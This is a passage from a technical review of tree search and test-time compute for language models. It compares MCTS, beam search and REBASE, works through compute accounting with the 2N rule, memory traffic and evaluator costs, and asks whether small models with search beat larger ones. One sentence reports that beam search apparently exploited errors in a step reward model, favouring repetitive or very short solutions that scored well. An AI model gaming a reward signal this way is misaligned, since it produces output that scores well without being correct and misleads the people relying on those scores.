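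| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | 70.4% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, budget-aware MCTS | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Averaged over the three budgets, the change improved on ordinary MCTS by 4.6 points for the 7B model, 4.0 for the 32B model and 4.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. At 30,000 tokens, however, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with repeated sampling.

Search can also use fewer tokens by not exploring nearly identical alternatives. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that most continuations of the same partial solution were near-duplicates in beam search with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. When the proposed next steps are alike, their method keeps only the best two and requests two continuations of each instead of four. With GPT-4o on MATH-500, this cut beam search from 38,000 tokens per problem to 23,000, while accuracy went from 68% to 67%.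 The largest saving, which mainly reflects waste in the original search, was for Qwen3-32B with MCTS, from 134,000 tokens to 14,000, with accuracy of 88% before and 89% after.

### Ceilings that move with the controller

Accuracy can stop rising as the budget grows because of the search controller, not only because the model is too small. The controller caused the 7B Qwen model to level off at about 66% with ordinary MCTS, since the same model reached 71% with the budget-aware version and 70% with plain repeated sampling. Model size also mattered, as the 7B model was still almost ten points behind the 32B model when both used the budget-aware controller.

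In the Levin experiments, changing the temperature used to compute each state's cost moved the plateau for Llama 3.2 3B on four-step Blocksworld problems. At a very low temperature, the search committed early, like depth-first search, and solved 4.5% of problems in 5 seconds and about 8.5% in 20. At moderate temperatures, it solved fewer than 4% in 5 seconds but between 10.5% and 12% in 20. A test with only the 5-second limit would have favored the very low temperature, even though its plateau was lower.

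Most of these tests used small models. ReSCALE was tested only on a 7B model, Levin search on models from 1B to 8B, and the width-limited search on 8B and 14B models. The overestimation study used three models of 7B to 8B. Miyamoto et al. and Huang et al. tested models of up to 32B, about four times the size of their smaller models. Huang et al. also tested GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published.

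Larger models have the same problem. With a step reward model as evaluator, Huang and colleagues found that MCTS and beam search both scored 8.9% on AIME 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-32B, MCTS scored 16.0% against 33.3% for beam search, despite using nearly twice as many tokens. Agarwal and colleagues tested the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which has 671B parameters, using a beam search that kept the most probable text and had no separate evaluator. Accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two. None of these studies ran the same evaluator-guided controller on both a small model and one known to have more than 100B parameters, so they can't show whether better controllers help very large models as much as small ones.

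## What search costs

Published compute budgets for search often leave out some of the compute used, such as what an evaluator uses to score steps. A reader checking a claim of equal compute needs to know how much compute each model in the system uses per token, and how many tokens each model read and wrote.

### The 2N rule

For each token, a model multiplies nearly every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard approximation for inference and 6N per token for training, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. The 2N rule applies to tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

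An 8B model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token and a 70B model about 140 billion. The table assumes answers of equal length and an evaluator that reads each answer once.

| System | Operations per token of answer | Answers for the price of one 70B answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model alone | 140 billion | 1 |
| 8B model alone | 16 billion | 8.8 |
| 8B generator, 8B evaluator | 32 billion | 4.4 |
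| 8B generator, 70B evaluator | 156 billion | 0.9 |

Generating one answer with a 70B model takes about as much compute as generating nine with an 8B model, or about four if another 8B model has to read and score them. If a 70B model does the scoring, a single 8B answer takes more compute than an unscored 70B answer. Generating with the 70B model and scoring with the 8B model takes the same total compute, 156 billion operations per answer token. But in the Game of 24 experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, a large generator with a small evaluator did far better than the reverse.

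### What the evaluator adds

Leaving the evaluator out of a compute budget understates the total by a larger proportion when the generator is small. Miyamoto and colleagues, for example, left a 7B reward model out of their budgets. If it read each token once, counting it would double the compute for their 7B generator but add only 22% for their 32B one. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) includes tests of a 3B generator with a 7B evaluator, where scoring a token takes more than twice as many operations as generating it.

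An evaluator that writes out its checks uses even more compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared voting with such an evaluator, which checked each solution 32 times. If a check were as long as a solution, one checked solution would take as much compute as 33 unchecked ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the evaluator needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. It beat voting's best result by 3.8%, but used 128 times as much compute. A graph of accuracy against the number of solutions would not show this extra compute, because it would count checked and unchecked solutions equally.

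In their 2026 survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues advise spending roughly 20% to 30% of inference compute on evaluation. An 8B evaluator that processes everything an 8B model generates already uses 50%. The advice is hard to verify because, as they also complain, many papers don't report how much compute their evaluators used.

### Discarded steps and repeated reading

The length of the final answer is a poor measure of how much compute a search uses. In the earlier beam-search example, the program generates 320 steps, and about 300 of them never appear in the 20-step answer.

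The model may also read the same text many times, because each call repeats the problem and the steps so far. If a problem takes 200 tokens to state and each of 20 steps takes 100, the model reads 23,000 tokens to write 2,000, even without branching. Serving software can avoid most of this rereading by keeping the results of earlier processing, and branches that start the same way can share them.

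Some papers report figures that assume such sharing, although their experiments ran without it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, for example, uses two versions of a 7B evaluator that differ only in the last 4 of 28 layers. The experiments ran the two versions separately, for a total of 14B parameters, but the paper's cost table uses 8B, which would be the total if they shared the first 24 layers.

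### What Tree of Thoughts cost

Yao and colleagues published the cost of their 2023 experiments with GPT-4. These are the averages per Game of 24 puzzle.

| Method | Tokens written | Prompt tokens | Cost | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| ToT | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

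ToT appears to use fewer prompt tokens and fewer generated tokens than the 100 chains, yet it costs more. At the time, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand generated tokens. Those prices give $0.14 and $0.47 for the first two rows, close to the published costs, but only $0.37 for ToT.

The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. With 14,000 prompt tokens instead of 1,400, the cost comes to $0.75. The larger number also fits the method better, because ToT sends a new prompt, with instructions and examples, for each state it scores. If the larger number is right, prompt tokens made up more than half the cost.

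Yao and colleagues could have bought about 157 chains for $0.74. Coverage rose from 4% with one chain to 49% with 100, or about 22 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 157 chains would solve about 53% of the puzzles, so ToT would still lead by roughly 20 points at equal cost.

The extra cost depends on the task. For a short piece of creative writing, ToT cost $0.32 and a single chain $0.07. Yao and colleagues estimate that ToT can need between 5 and 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain. They also point out that stopping the search as soon as it finds a solution is an easy way to reduce the cost.

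### Memory traffic

Fetching numbers from memory can limit a chip's speed, but counting operations assumes that only arithmetic does. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) models a data-center chip that performs 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and reads 8 trillion bytes per second. This chip could do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

Much of this reading comes from the key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for every token in this cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. To write each new token, it normally reads the whole cache, which grows with the text. Writing twice as many tokens therefore requires about four times as much cache reading.

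Small models have large caches for their size. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB in Qwen3-0.6B, almost three times the size of the model, and 8 GB in Qwen3-32B. The table uses the chip described above to convert the reading time into operations.

| Cost of the next token after 32,000 | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by the 2N rule | 1.2 billion | 64 billion |
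| Operations the chip could do while reading the cache | 985 billion | 2,250 billion |
| Total | 986 billion | 2,314 billion |

By the 2N rule, the larger model costs 53 times as much per token. With memory included, it costs only 2.3 times as much.

Sadhukhan and colleagues combined operations and memory in this way to recalculate which Qwen3 model, from 0.6B to 32B, was most accurate on AIME 2024 at each budget. When they counted only operations, every size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When they also counted memory, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at accuracies below 40%, and the 0.6B model was best only where accuracy was negligible.

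One study concludes that below about 14B parameters, compute is better used on a larger model than on longer reasoning or more attempts. Above that size, longer reasoning becomes the better use of compute. Choosing models this way reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

Comparing the 14B and 4B models shows how the ranking reverses. Counting only operations, Sadhukhan and colleagues treat 8,000 tokens from the 14B model as equivalent to 24,000 from the 4B model, which is enough to finish most of the problems. If cache reading dominates, the 4B model can write only about 9,000 tokens on the same budget. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters increases the cache by a factor of only 1.18, so the 14B model's cache is about 1.35 times as large per token. The amount of cache read grows with the square of the length, so the 4B model can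 write only √1.35, or 1.16, times as many tokens as the 14B model.

The threshold varies by model family, and was 7B rather than 14B for Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The resource estimates are calculated from the chip's specifications and assume that a data center processes many requests together, so the requests share the work of reading the model's parameters. On a personal computer with one user, reading the parameters can account for most of the work, so a small model may be the better choice. Small models also become competitive again with sparse attention, in which the model reads only selected parts of the cache.

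The tests used long chains and repeated sampling with a perfect checker, not tree search. In tree search, if branches share a long prefix, the model could read that part of the cache once for all of them, which would reduce the penalty on small models.

### Waiting time

Two methods with the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. Given enough chips, a program can generate 100 complete answers at once and wait only for the longest. A beam search through 20 levels has to generate and score every candidate step at one level before it can start the next.

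Adding chips gives a limited speedup when a model writes one long chain. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, timed reasoning models with 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters on MATH-500. Splitting a 14B model across four chips made it 1.7 times as fast on average, so each answer used about 2.4 times as much chip time. The 1.5B models ran more slowly on several chips than on one, probably because coordination between chips took so much time.

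Speculative decoding worked better. A simple predictor guesses the next few tokens and the model checks all the guesses in one pass, which consistently shortened the wait. The study is preliminary and covers one benchmark on one kind of hardware, but Zhao and colleagues are right that the method with the fewest operations may not be the fastest or the cheapest to run.

### Active and total parameters

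Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235B parameters but uses only 22B per token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up, while the active number influences the amount of computation (*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, 2026).

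The N in the 2N rule is the number of active parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B therefore needs about 44 billion operations per token, fewer than the 64 billion of a 32B dense model, which uses all its parameters every time. But the hardware still has to hold all 235B parameters and, when it serves many requests, read most of them. If each token uses one in s experts and the chip processes b tokens together, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected share of experts it reads as

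1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

This Qwen model uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, so s is 16. One token needs 6% of the experts, 16 tokens together need 64%, and 64 tokens need 98%.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 and a hypothetical dense model of equal quality would generate tokens on 64 chips, with 128,000 tokens of context per request. DeepSeek-V3 could serve 244 requests at once, but each expert would receive only about eight tokens at a time, so the chips would do little computation for each parameter they read. The dense model would use each parameter for all of its 267 requests and generate tokens 4.5 times as fast, despite needing more operations.

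The result comes from a calculation that assumes the dense model needs five times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 has active. That factor comes partly from training experiments with far smaller models. The dense model's advantage disappears when a chip handles very few requests, because the mixture-of-experts model then reads fewer parameters. Still, comparing models only by active parameters can understate the cost of running a very large one.

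### Planning training and inference together

Comparisons between existing models usually treat training as already paid for. A developer who has yet to train the model can choose its size with its later use in mind. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then processes M tokens in use needs about

6ND + 2NM

operations over its lifetime. The best-known guide to training, the Chinchilla rule, minimizes only the first term and recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter.

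Sardana and colleagues minimized the total computation for training and use. In one example, a developer expects a 13B model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7B model on more data until it reaches the same quality would save 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² operations in use, so its extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²². The savings in use make up for this after roughly 600 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 600 million questions with one answer each but only 6 million with 100 answers each, so heavy search makes the extra training worthwhile after far fewer questions.

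Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, accounted for repeated sampling when choosing model size and the amount of training data. They fixed separate budgets for training and inference, so a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. They then fitted formulas for coverage to 106 models with 5M to 901M parameters. The best choice was consistently a much smaller model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

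Roberts and colleagues confirmed this with models they trained themselves. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, a 37M model trained on about 115 billion tokens reached 49.9% coverage, compared with 27.3% for a 455M model trained on about 9 billion tokens. Training both models took the same amount of compute, but the compute allowed for inference gave the small model 27 attempts and the larger one about two. The small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after further training on the three tasks where this was tested.

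These results favor small models, while *Kinetics* favors larger ones, largely because the two studies count different things. Roberts and colleagues count operations per token and leave out memory traffic, the length of the answers and the compute needed to check them. They measure coverage, so their result assumes a perfect checker. They tested only models under 1B parameters on simple questions, so their forecasts for large models are extrapolations.

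### A standard for reporting compute

Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can fairly rank the published tree-search methods at equal compute without running them all again, because the papers use different hardware and often omit the evaluator's tokens. They propose that future papers report four quantities separately: the generator's operations, the evaluator's operations, the cost of outside checks such as running code, and the elapsed time. The first three add up to

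total ≈ 2 × P_gen × T_gen + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + C_check,

where P is a model's number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it processes and C_check is the cost of the outside checks.

They also recommend reporting accuracy at a range of compute budgets, tokens used per solved problem, and how much of the theoretical speed-up from parallel hardware a method achieves in practice. The 2023 figures show why one such number isn't enough. ToT cost $1.00 per solved puzzle, the 100 chains $0.96 and the 100 direct answers $0.39. Direct answers look the most efficient because they solved only a third of the puzzles, presumably the easier ones. A curve of accuracy against budget would show both their low cost and their lower accuracy.

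The proposed total omits memory traffic, so it would greatly understate the resources that the 4B model in *Kinetics* needs for long chains. Elapsed time would reflect some of the difference, if authors also state which chips they used and how many requests they ran at once.

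## Small models with search against larger models

In mathematics, a small model with search can beat a much larger model that answers once. Whether the small model is the better use of compute depends on what the larger model could do with the same amount, and on whether the evaluator's compute is counted. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues) used Google's PaLM 2. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used mainly Llemma, a family of math models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

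| Study | Small model | Larger model | What the larger model did | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | About 14 times larger | Answered once | Same size as the small model |
| Wu and colleagues | Llemma 7B | Llemma 34B | Used the same search methods | 34B |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 1B and 3B | Llama 405B | Answered once | 1.5B to 72B |

### Search and revision with PaLM 2

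Snell and colleagues split 500 MATH test questions into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2-S* solved each question in 2,048 attempts. They also trained a step reward model from the same base model, using automatic labels based on PaLM 2-S*'s own continuations. An earlier version trained on the large human-labelled dataset had worked badly, because even best-of-N found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly.

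"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compares best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search. In lookahead search, the generator produces up to k further steps after each candidate step, and the reward model scores the solution at that point. This should make the score more accurate, but it multiplies the compute required by k + 1.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind it at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used. In the two easiest groups of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while in the third and fourth it stayed ahead of best-of-N. No method made much progress in the hardest group. Some of the solutions that beam search chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, so the search was probably exploiting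 errors in the reward model.

The other method was revision, in which the model rewrites its own answer several times. Snell and colleagues trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, choosing wrong answers that resembled the right one. Accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the fourth. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so a vote or an evaluator had to choose among all the versions. With this selection step, a series of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers. Easy questions did best with revisions alone, and harder ones with a mixture of revisions and independent answers.

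### Matching training and inference compute

To compare the small model with one about 14 times larger, Snell and colleagues counted training as well as use. With N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens generated in use, the small model needs about 6ND + 2NT operations, as before. A model M times larger needs M times as much for both. If the small model may spend the same total, it can multiply its inference compute by a factor k, where

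6ND + 2NkT = M(6ND + 2NT).

Solving for k gives

k = M + 3(D/T)(M − 1).

The result depends heavily on R = T/D, the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens. These are the allowances for M = 14 at the three ratios in the paper.

| R | Use of the model | Small model's inference allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Light | 258 times |
| 0.79 | Nearly as many tokens as in training | 63 times |
| 22 | Heavy | 16 times |

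When a model answers few questions, most of the compute goes to training, so not training the larger model frees a lot of compute for each question. When it answers many questions, that saving is spread more thinly and k approaches 14. For a buyer choosing between two existing models, k is also 14, because both have already been trained.

These allowances leave out the compute used by the evaluator. If a reward model as large as the generator reads every token once, the small model can generate only half as many answers within the same compute, or about 129, 32 and 8. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of evidence on dividing compute, reports that the 2025 edition doubles the compute counted for inference to cover the evaluator. That edition also halves the three ratios. If the doubling applies to both models, the two changes cancel and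 the small model keeps its original allowances, although a larger model that answers once needs no evaluator.

### Where the small model won

On easy and medium questions, PaLM 2-S* with extra inference compute generally beat the larger model when R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, was below 1. On easy questions, it often stayed ahead at higher R too. The larger model was more often the better choice on harder questions, and at high R in general. On the hardest questions, the small model almost never proposed a correct solution. Snell and colleagues found very little benefit from extra inference compute on these questions and recommend more training instead.

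The larger model in Snell and colleagues' comparison may have been weaker than one the same compute could have produced. They increased the number of parameters but kept the training data fixed, whereas developers normally increase both.

Emadi checks studies like this one for three differences from a real purchasing decision. A study may count success before the system has chosen an answer, use information that a working system won't have, or leave out some costs. Snell and colleagues avoid the first problem by scoring the single answer the system returns. Their main comparison has the second problem, because they used the answer key to sort the questions by difficulty. Sorting by the reward model's scores instead gave similar results for search, except at high budgets.

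Sorting questions by difficulty with either method took 2,048 samples per question, which the budget doesn't include. That is eight times the 256 generations used in the largest search. A working system would need a way to estimate difficulty that takes much less compute, or could reuse some of those samples in the search.

### How REBASE divides its budget

Wu and colleagues designed a tree search called REBASE (reward balanced search) that costs little more than sampling the same number of complete solutions. A beam search gives each surviving state the same number of continuations. REBASE gives more to states with higher scores:

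1. The generator writes N versions of the first step.
2. A step reward model scores each partial solution.
3. The program subtracts the number of finished solutions from the budget. It divides the remaining budget, B, among the unfinished ones. A solution with score R_j gets B × exp(R_j/0.1) / Σ exp(R_k/0.1) continuations, rounded to a whole number.
4. The generator writes those continuations, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has about N complete solutions.
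5. The program takes a vote in which each solution counts in proportion to its score.

Suppose N is 4 and the first steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The formula gives 2.79, 1.02, 0.14 and 0.05, so the best step gets three continuations, the next gets one and the program drops the other two. If the scores had been almost equal, each step would have received one continuation, so the search commits early only when the reward model's scores differ clearly.

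Llemma 7B scored 46.8% on MATH-500 with 32 solutions from REBASE. It scored 45.5% with a weighted vote over 256 independent solutions, which used nearly seven times as much generator compute. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling at every budget because it left many solutions unfinished, which left fewer votes to count.

On MATH, REBASE did much better than independent sampling on the harder problems (levels 3 to 5 of five) and about as well on the easier ones. It also worked outside mathematics. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it raised Llama 3 8B's pass rate from 63% to 69.6% with eight samples and from 79% to 81.4% with 64, at roughly equal generator compute.

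### Llemma 7B against 34B

This study let both model sizes use search. The compute figures in the third column are from the paper. The fourth column adds the reward model's compute, assuming that the reward model reads each generated token once.

| Model and method on MATH-500 | Solutions | Generator operations, trillions | With reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one answer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30.0% |
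| 34B, one answer | 1 | 19 | 19 | 33.0% |
| 7B, plain vote | 32 | 125 | 125 | 41.0% |
| 34B, plain vote | 8 | 152 | 152 | 39.9% |
| 7B, REBASE | 32 | 148 | 867 | 46.8% |
| 34B, REBASE | 8 | 177 | 354 | 42.9% |
| 34B, REBASE | 32 | 708 | 1,416 | 49.2% |

According to the published figures, the 7B model with REBASE beats the 34B model by 3.9 points while using less compute. Wu and colleagues conclude that the 7B model reaches the same accuracy with about half the compute, and that it is usually the best size within the budgets they tested.

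The published compute count appears to cover only the generator, because it is the same for a plain vote as for best-of-N, which needs a reward model. Every generator in the study used the same 34B reward model. With the reward model included, the 7B search uses about 2.4 times as much compute as the 34B search it beat. With that much compute, the 34B model could generate about 20 REBASE solutions. Its measured scores with 8 and 32 solutions suggest an accuracy of around 47% with 20, which would be roughly level with the 7B model.

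A plain vote gives a cleaner comparison because it needs no reward model. The 7B model was 1.1 points ahead on MATH-500, but a lead that small means little on 500 problems. On GSM8K, the 34B model scored 84.3% to the 7B model's 80.0%, but used about a fifth more compute. The evidence for the smaller model is therefore much weaker than the published count suggests.

With 32 REBASE solutions each, the 7B model gained 16.8 points over a single answer and the 34B model in the same family gained 16.2. With search, the larger model still scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller one.

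### Where the curves level off

Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia models from 410M to 12B on GSM8K, using weighted votes over different numbers of samples. At small budgets, the smaller models were more accurate because they could draw more samples. As the budget grew, their accuracy leveled off and larger models overtook them. The 7B Llemma model likewise stayed ahead of the 34B model on MATH until it had drawn about 128 samples.

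The researchers fitted a line to the best Pythia size N at each inference budget C:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03.

According to this formula, the best use of ten times as much compute is a model about 6.9 times larger that generates only about 1.45 times as many tokens. So although small models perform better at small budgets, nearly all of any increase should go to a larger model.

The accuracy of a weighted vote levels off for much the same reason as that of a plain vote. With enough samples, the weighted vote selects the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. Suppose the right answer appears in 20% of samples with an average score of 0.9, and one wrong answer appears in 30% with an average score of 0.5. The products are 0.18 and 0.15, so the right answer wins, although it would lose a plain vote.

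On MATH, REBASE leveled off later than independent sampling and at a higher accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that pruning bad steps increases the share of final solutions that are correct.

### A 1B model above a 405B model

Liu and colleagues used newer models and several reward models. For each generator, they looked for the best combination of a reward model and one of three methods: best-of-N, beam search, and a version of beam search that runs several separate trees to keep the solutions varied.

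With a budget of 512, Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with a single chain of thought, a difference of four problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the 1B model solved three of 30 problems and the 405B model solved seven. The 3B model did better than both, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and solving nine of the AIME problems.

The paper also compares compute, giving 3.07 × 10¹⁷ inference operations for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model, a reduction of 28%. These figures match the compute used by the generators alone. Under Emadi's test, omitted compute reverses a ranking if the system reported as using less omits more than the other does, by more than the reported difference. Here the reported difference is 1.18 × 10¹⁷ operations, and even the smallest reward model, with 1.5B parameters, would add about 1.54 × 10¹⁷. With a 7B reward model, the small system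 would use as much compute as 2.4 answers from the 405B model, and with the 72B reward model, as much as 18 answers.

The 405B model answered only once, which is a fair comparison when the small system uses about as much compute as that single answer. If the small system uses as much compute as 18 answers, the larger model should get 18 attempts and at least a vote among them. An improvement of one percentage point would have put the 405B model back ahead of the 1B model on MATH-500.

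Liu and colleagues also report that small models reduce total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That figure includes the compute for both training and answering the test questions, so nearly all of the reduction comes from training. If the 3B model needed the 72B reward model for every problem, the extra inference would cancel out the compute saved in training after about 2.5 billion problems, or sooner if the total includes the reward model's own training.

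A large reward model can still be worth using. Emadi illustrates this with a budget of 12 units, where each answer takes one unit to generate and has a 20% chance of being right. When a right answer is present, a weaker evaluator picks it out 65% of the time and uses 0.1 units per answer. A better evaluator succeeds 95% of the time and uses 0.8. The budget allows ten answers with the weaker evaluator, which gives 89% coverage but only 58% accuracy. It allows six with the better one, which gives 74% coverage and 70% accuracy.

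Some of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tried suited the generators poorly, and search with them sometimes did worse than majority voting. One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With one reward model, beam search with Llama-3.1-8B returned 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6, yet the reward model gave the final step a score of 0.81. With another reward model, the search returned the correct answer, 2,220, and the final step also scored 0.81, but the search used nearly three times as many tokens.

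### The gain by generator size

Liu and colleagues give the most complete set of results across model sizes. For each generator, the table compares one chain of thought, a plain vote and the best method they found on MATH-500. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Generator | One chain | Vote | Best method | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
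| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 44.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 31.2 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 23.6 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 14.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 10.8 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 8.0 | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 54% |
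| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 36.8 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 30.8 | 61% |

The gain in points shrinks steadily as models get larger in both families. Much of this is unavoidable, since the 72B model could gain at most 16.2 points. The share of errors removed falls far less among the Qwen models, from about 65% to 49%, and does not fall steadily among the Llama models.

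Results on a harder test also suggest that the gains shrink partly because there is less room for improvement. On AIME 2024, the 7B Qwen model went from solving 4 of the 30 problems to solving 11, a gain of 23 percentage points, compared with 14 points on MATH-500. The size of the AIME gain is uncertain because the test has so few problems.

The reward model may also contribute more when the generator is small. Replacing a 7B reward model with the 72B one raised the 7B generator's MATH-500 score from 88.0% to 91.0%. A 0.5B generator with a large reward model has access to far more mathematical ability than its own parameters provide, so its 45-point gain doesn't measure what it could do by judging its own answers.

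The best method also depended on the generator's size. Generators under 7B did best with best-of-N on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. The 72B generator did best with best-of-N at every level of difficulty, so its eight-point gain is not evidence that tree search helps a model of that size.

The table also does not show that weaker models always gain more, since even its weakest generator solved about a quarter of the problems in one try. In *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning*, Abdelhameed and Halim (2024) ran REBASE with a version of Mistral-7B that solved only 10.2% of 128 GSM8K questions with a six-way vote. The widest search, with 16 solutions, raised this to 12.5%, or three more questions. Wu and colleagues first trained the same base model on worked mathematics solutions. Their version solved 77.9% with one answer and 89.8% with REBASE. These results fit the earlier toy model,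 in which gains rise and then fall.

### When both sizes search

A small model with search can be more accurate than a larger model without it, but less accurate than the larger model with search. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with beam search and a step reward model was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. Liu and colleagues found that the 3B model with search scored 87.6%, compared with 82.4% for the 32B model with a single chain. The 32B model scored 90.6% when it had the same choice of methods.

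Size made little difference among the Qwen models from 7B to 72B. With the best method for each, they all scored between 90.6% and 91.8% on MATH-500, a range of six problems. Someone who only needs to solve problems like these has little reason to pay for a 72B generator. These results don't show whether the 72B model would do better on harder problems, and the reward models may be part of the reason the scores level off.

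Emadi distinguishes two ways to compare a small model using search with a larger model. To find out what model size does, researchers should change only the size. To find out which system to buy, they should tune the method for each model with similar effort and test the results on new problems. Showing that a carefully tuned small system beats one untuned answer from a large model doesn't settle either question.

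*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested general-purpose tree search with Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across both models and three datasets. Repeated scoring averages out random errors in the evaluator but not consistent bias, so the benefit eventually levels off. With a method that stops unpromising attempts early, the 4B model generally did better with aggressive pruning and the 20B model with cautious pruning, so using one setting for both could have favored either size.

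### Coding agents

In the one direct comparison on coding, the larger model gained more from search than the smaller one. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents that read a bug report, explore the project's files, edit the code and run tests. A task can take tens or hundreds of steps. At each step, the model proposes several actions and a reward model discards the weak ones, so the system doesn't have to finish every attempt before choosing between them.

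The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked.

| Agent | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9% | 40.7% | 1.8 | 3% |
| 30B-A3B | 63.5% | 71.2% | 7.7 | 21% |

The smaller agent gained about nine tasks, which could be chance, and the larger one gained about 38. The smaller agent was still failing on 59% of tasks, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its result. Over many steps, a generator that often proposes no good action will probably fail somewhere, even if the evaluator always picks the best action available.

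The 30B model takes up far more memory than the 4B model, but by the 2N rule it needs fewer operations per token because it is a mixture of experts that uses about 3B parameters for each token. The two models differ in architecture as well as size, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of size.

In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32B coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when a 32B evaluator chose among eight complete attempts. That evaluator predicts a test report for each attempt before judging it. When two earlier evaluators, of 14B and 32B, chose among eight attempts by the same agent, it solved only 59.4% and 59.6%, so the better evaluator accounts for nearly nine points of the improvement.

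## Models trained to search within their own reasoning

Reasoning models do part of the search within their own reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many long replies to each problem, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Trying an approach, checking it and backtracking often leads to correct answers, so the model learns to do these things more often.

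One view is that an outside search program adds little to a model that already searches within its own reasoning, because training already provides the benefit of search. Another is that each branch of an outside search becomes more useful, because a stronger model proposes and judges steps better.

Researchers have also taught models to search more directly. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, a model trained to imitate the classical search algorithm A* on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It learned to solve puzzles in fewer search steps. Other methods use trees to generate the replies a model learns from. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the few such methods branch where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and one of them, TreePO, reduces the computation needed to generate replies by up to 43%.

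### Search trees in a board game

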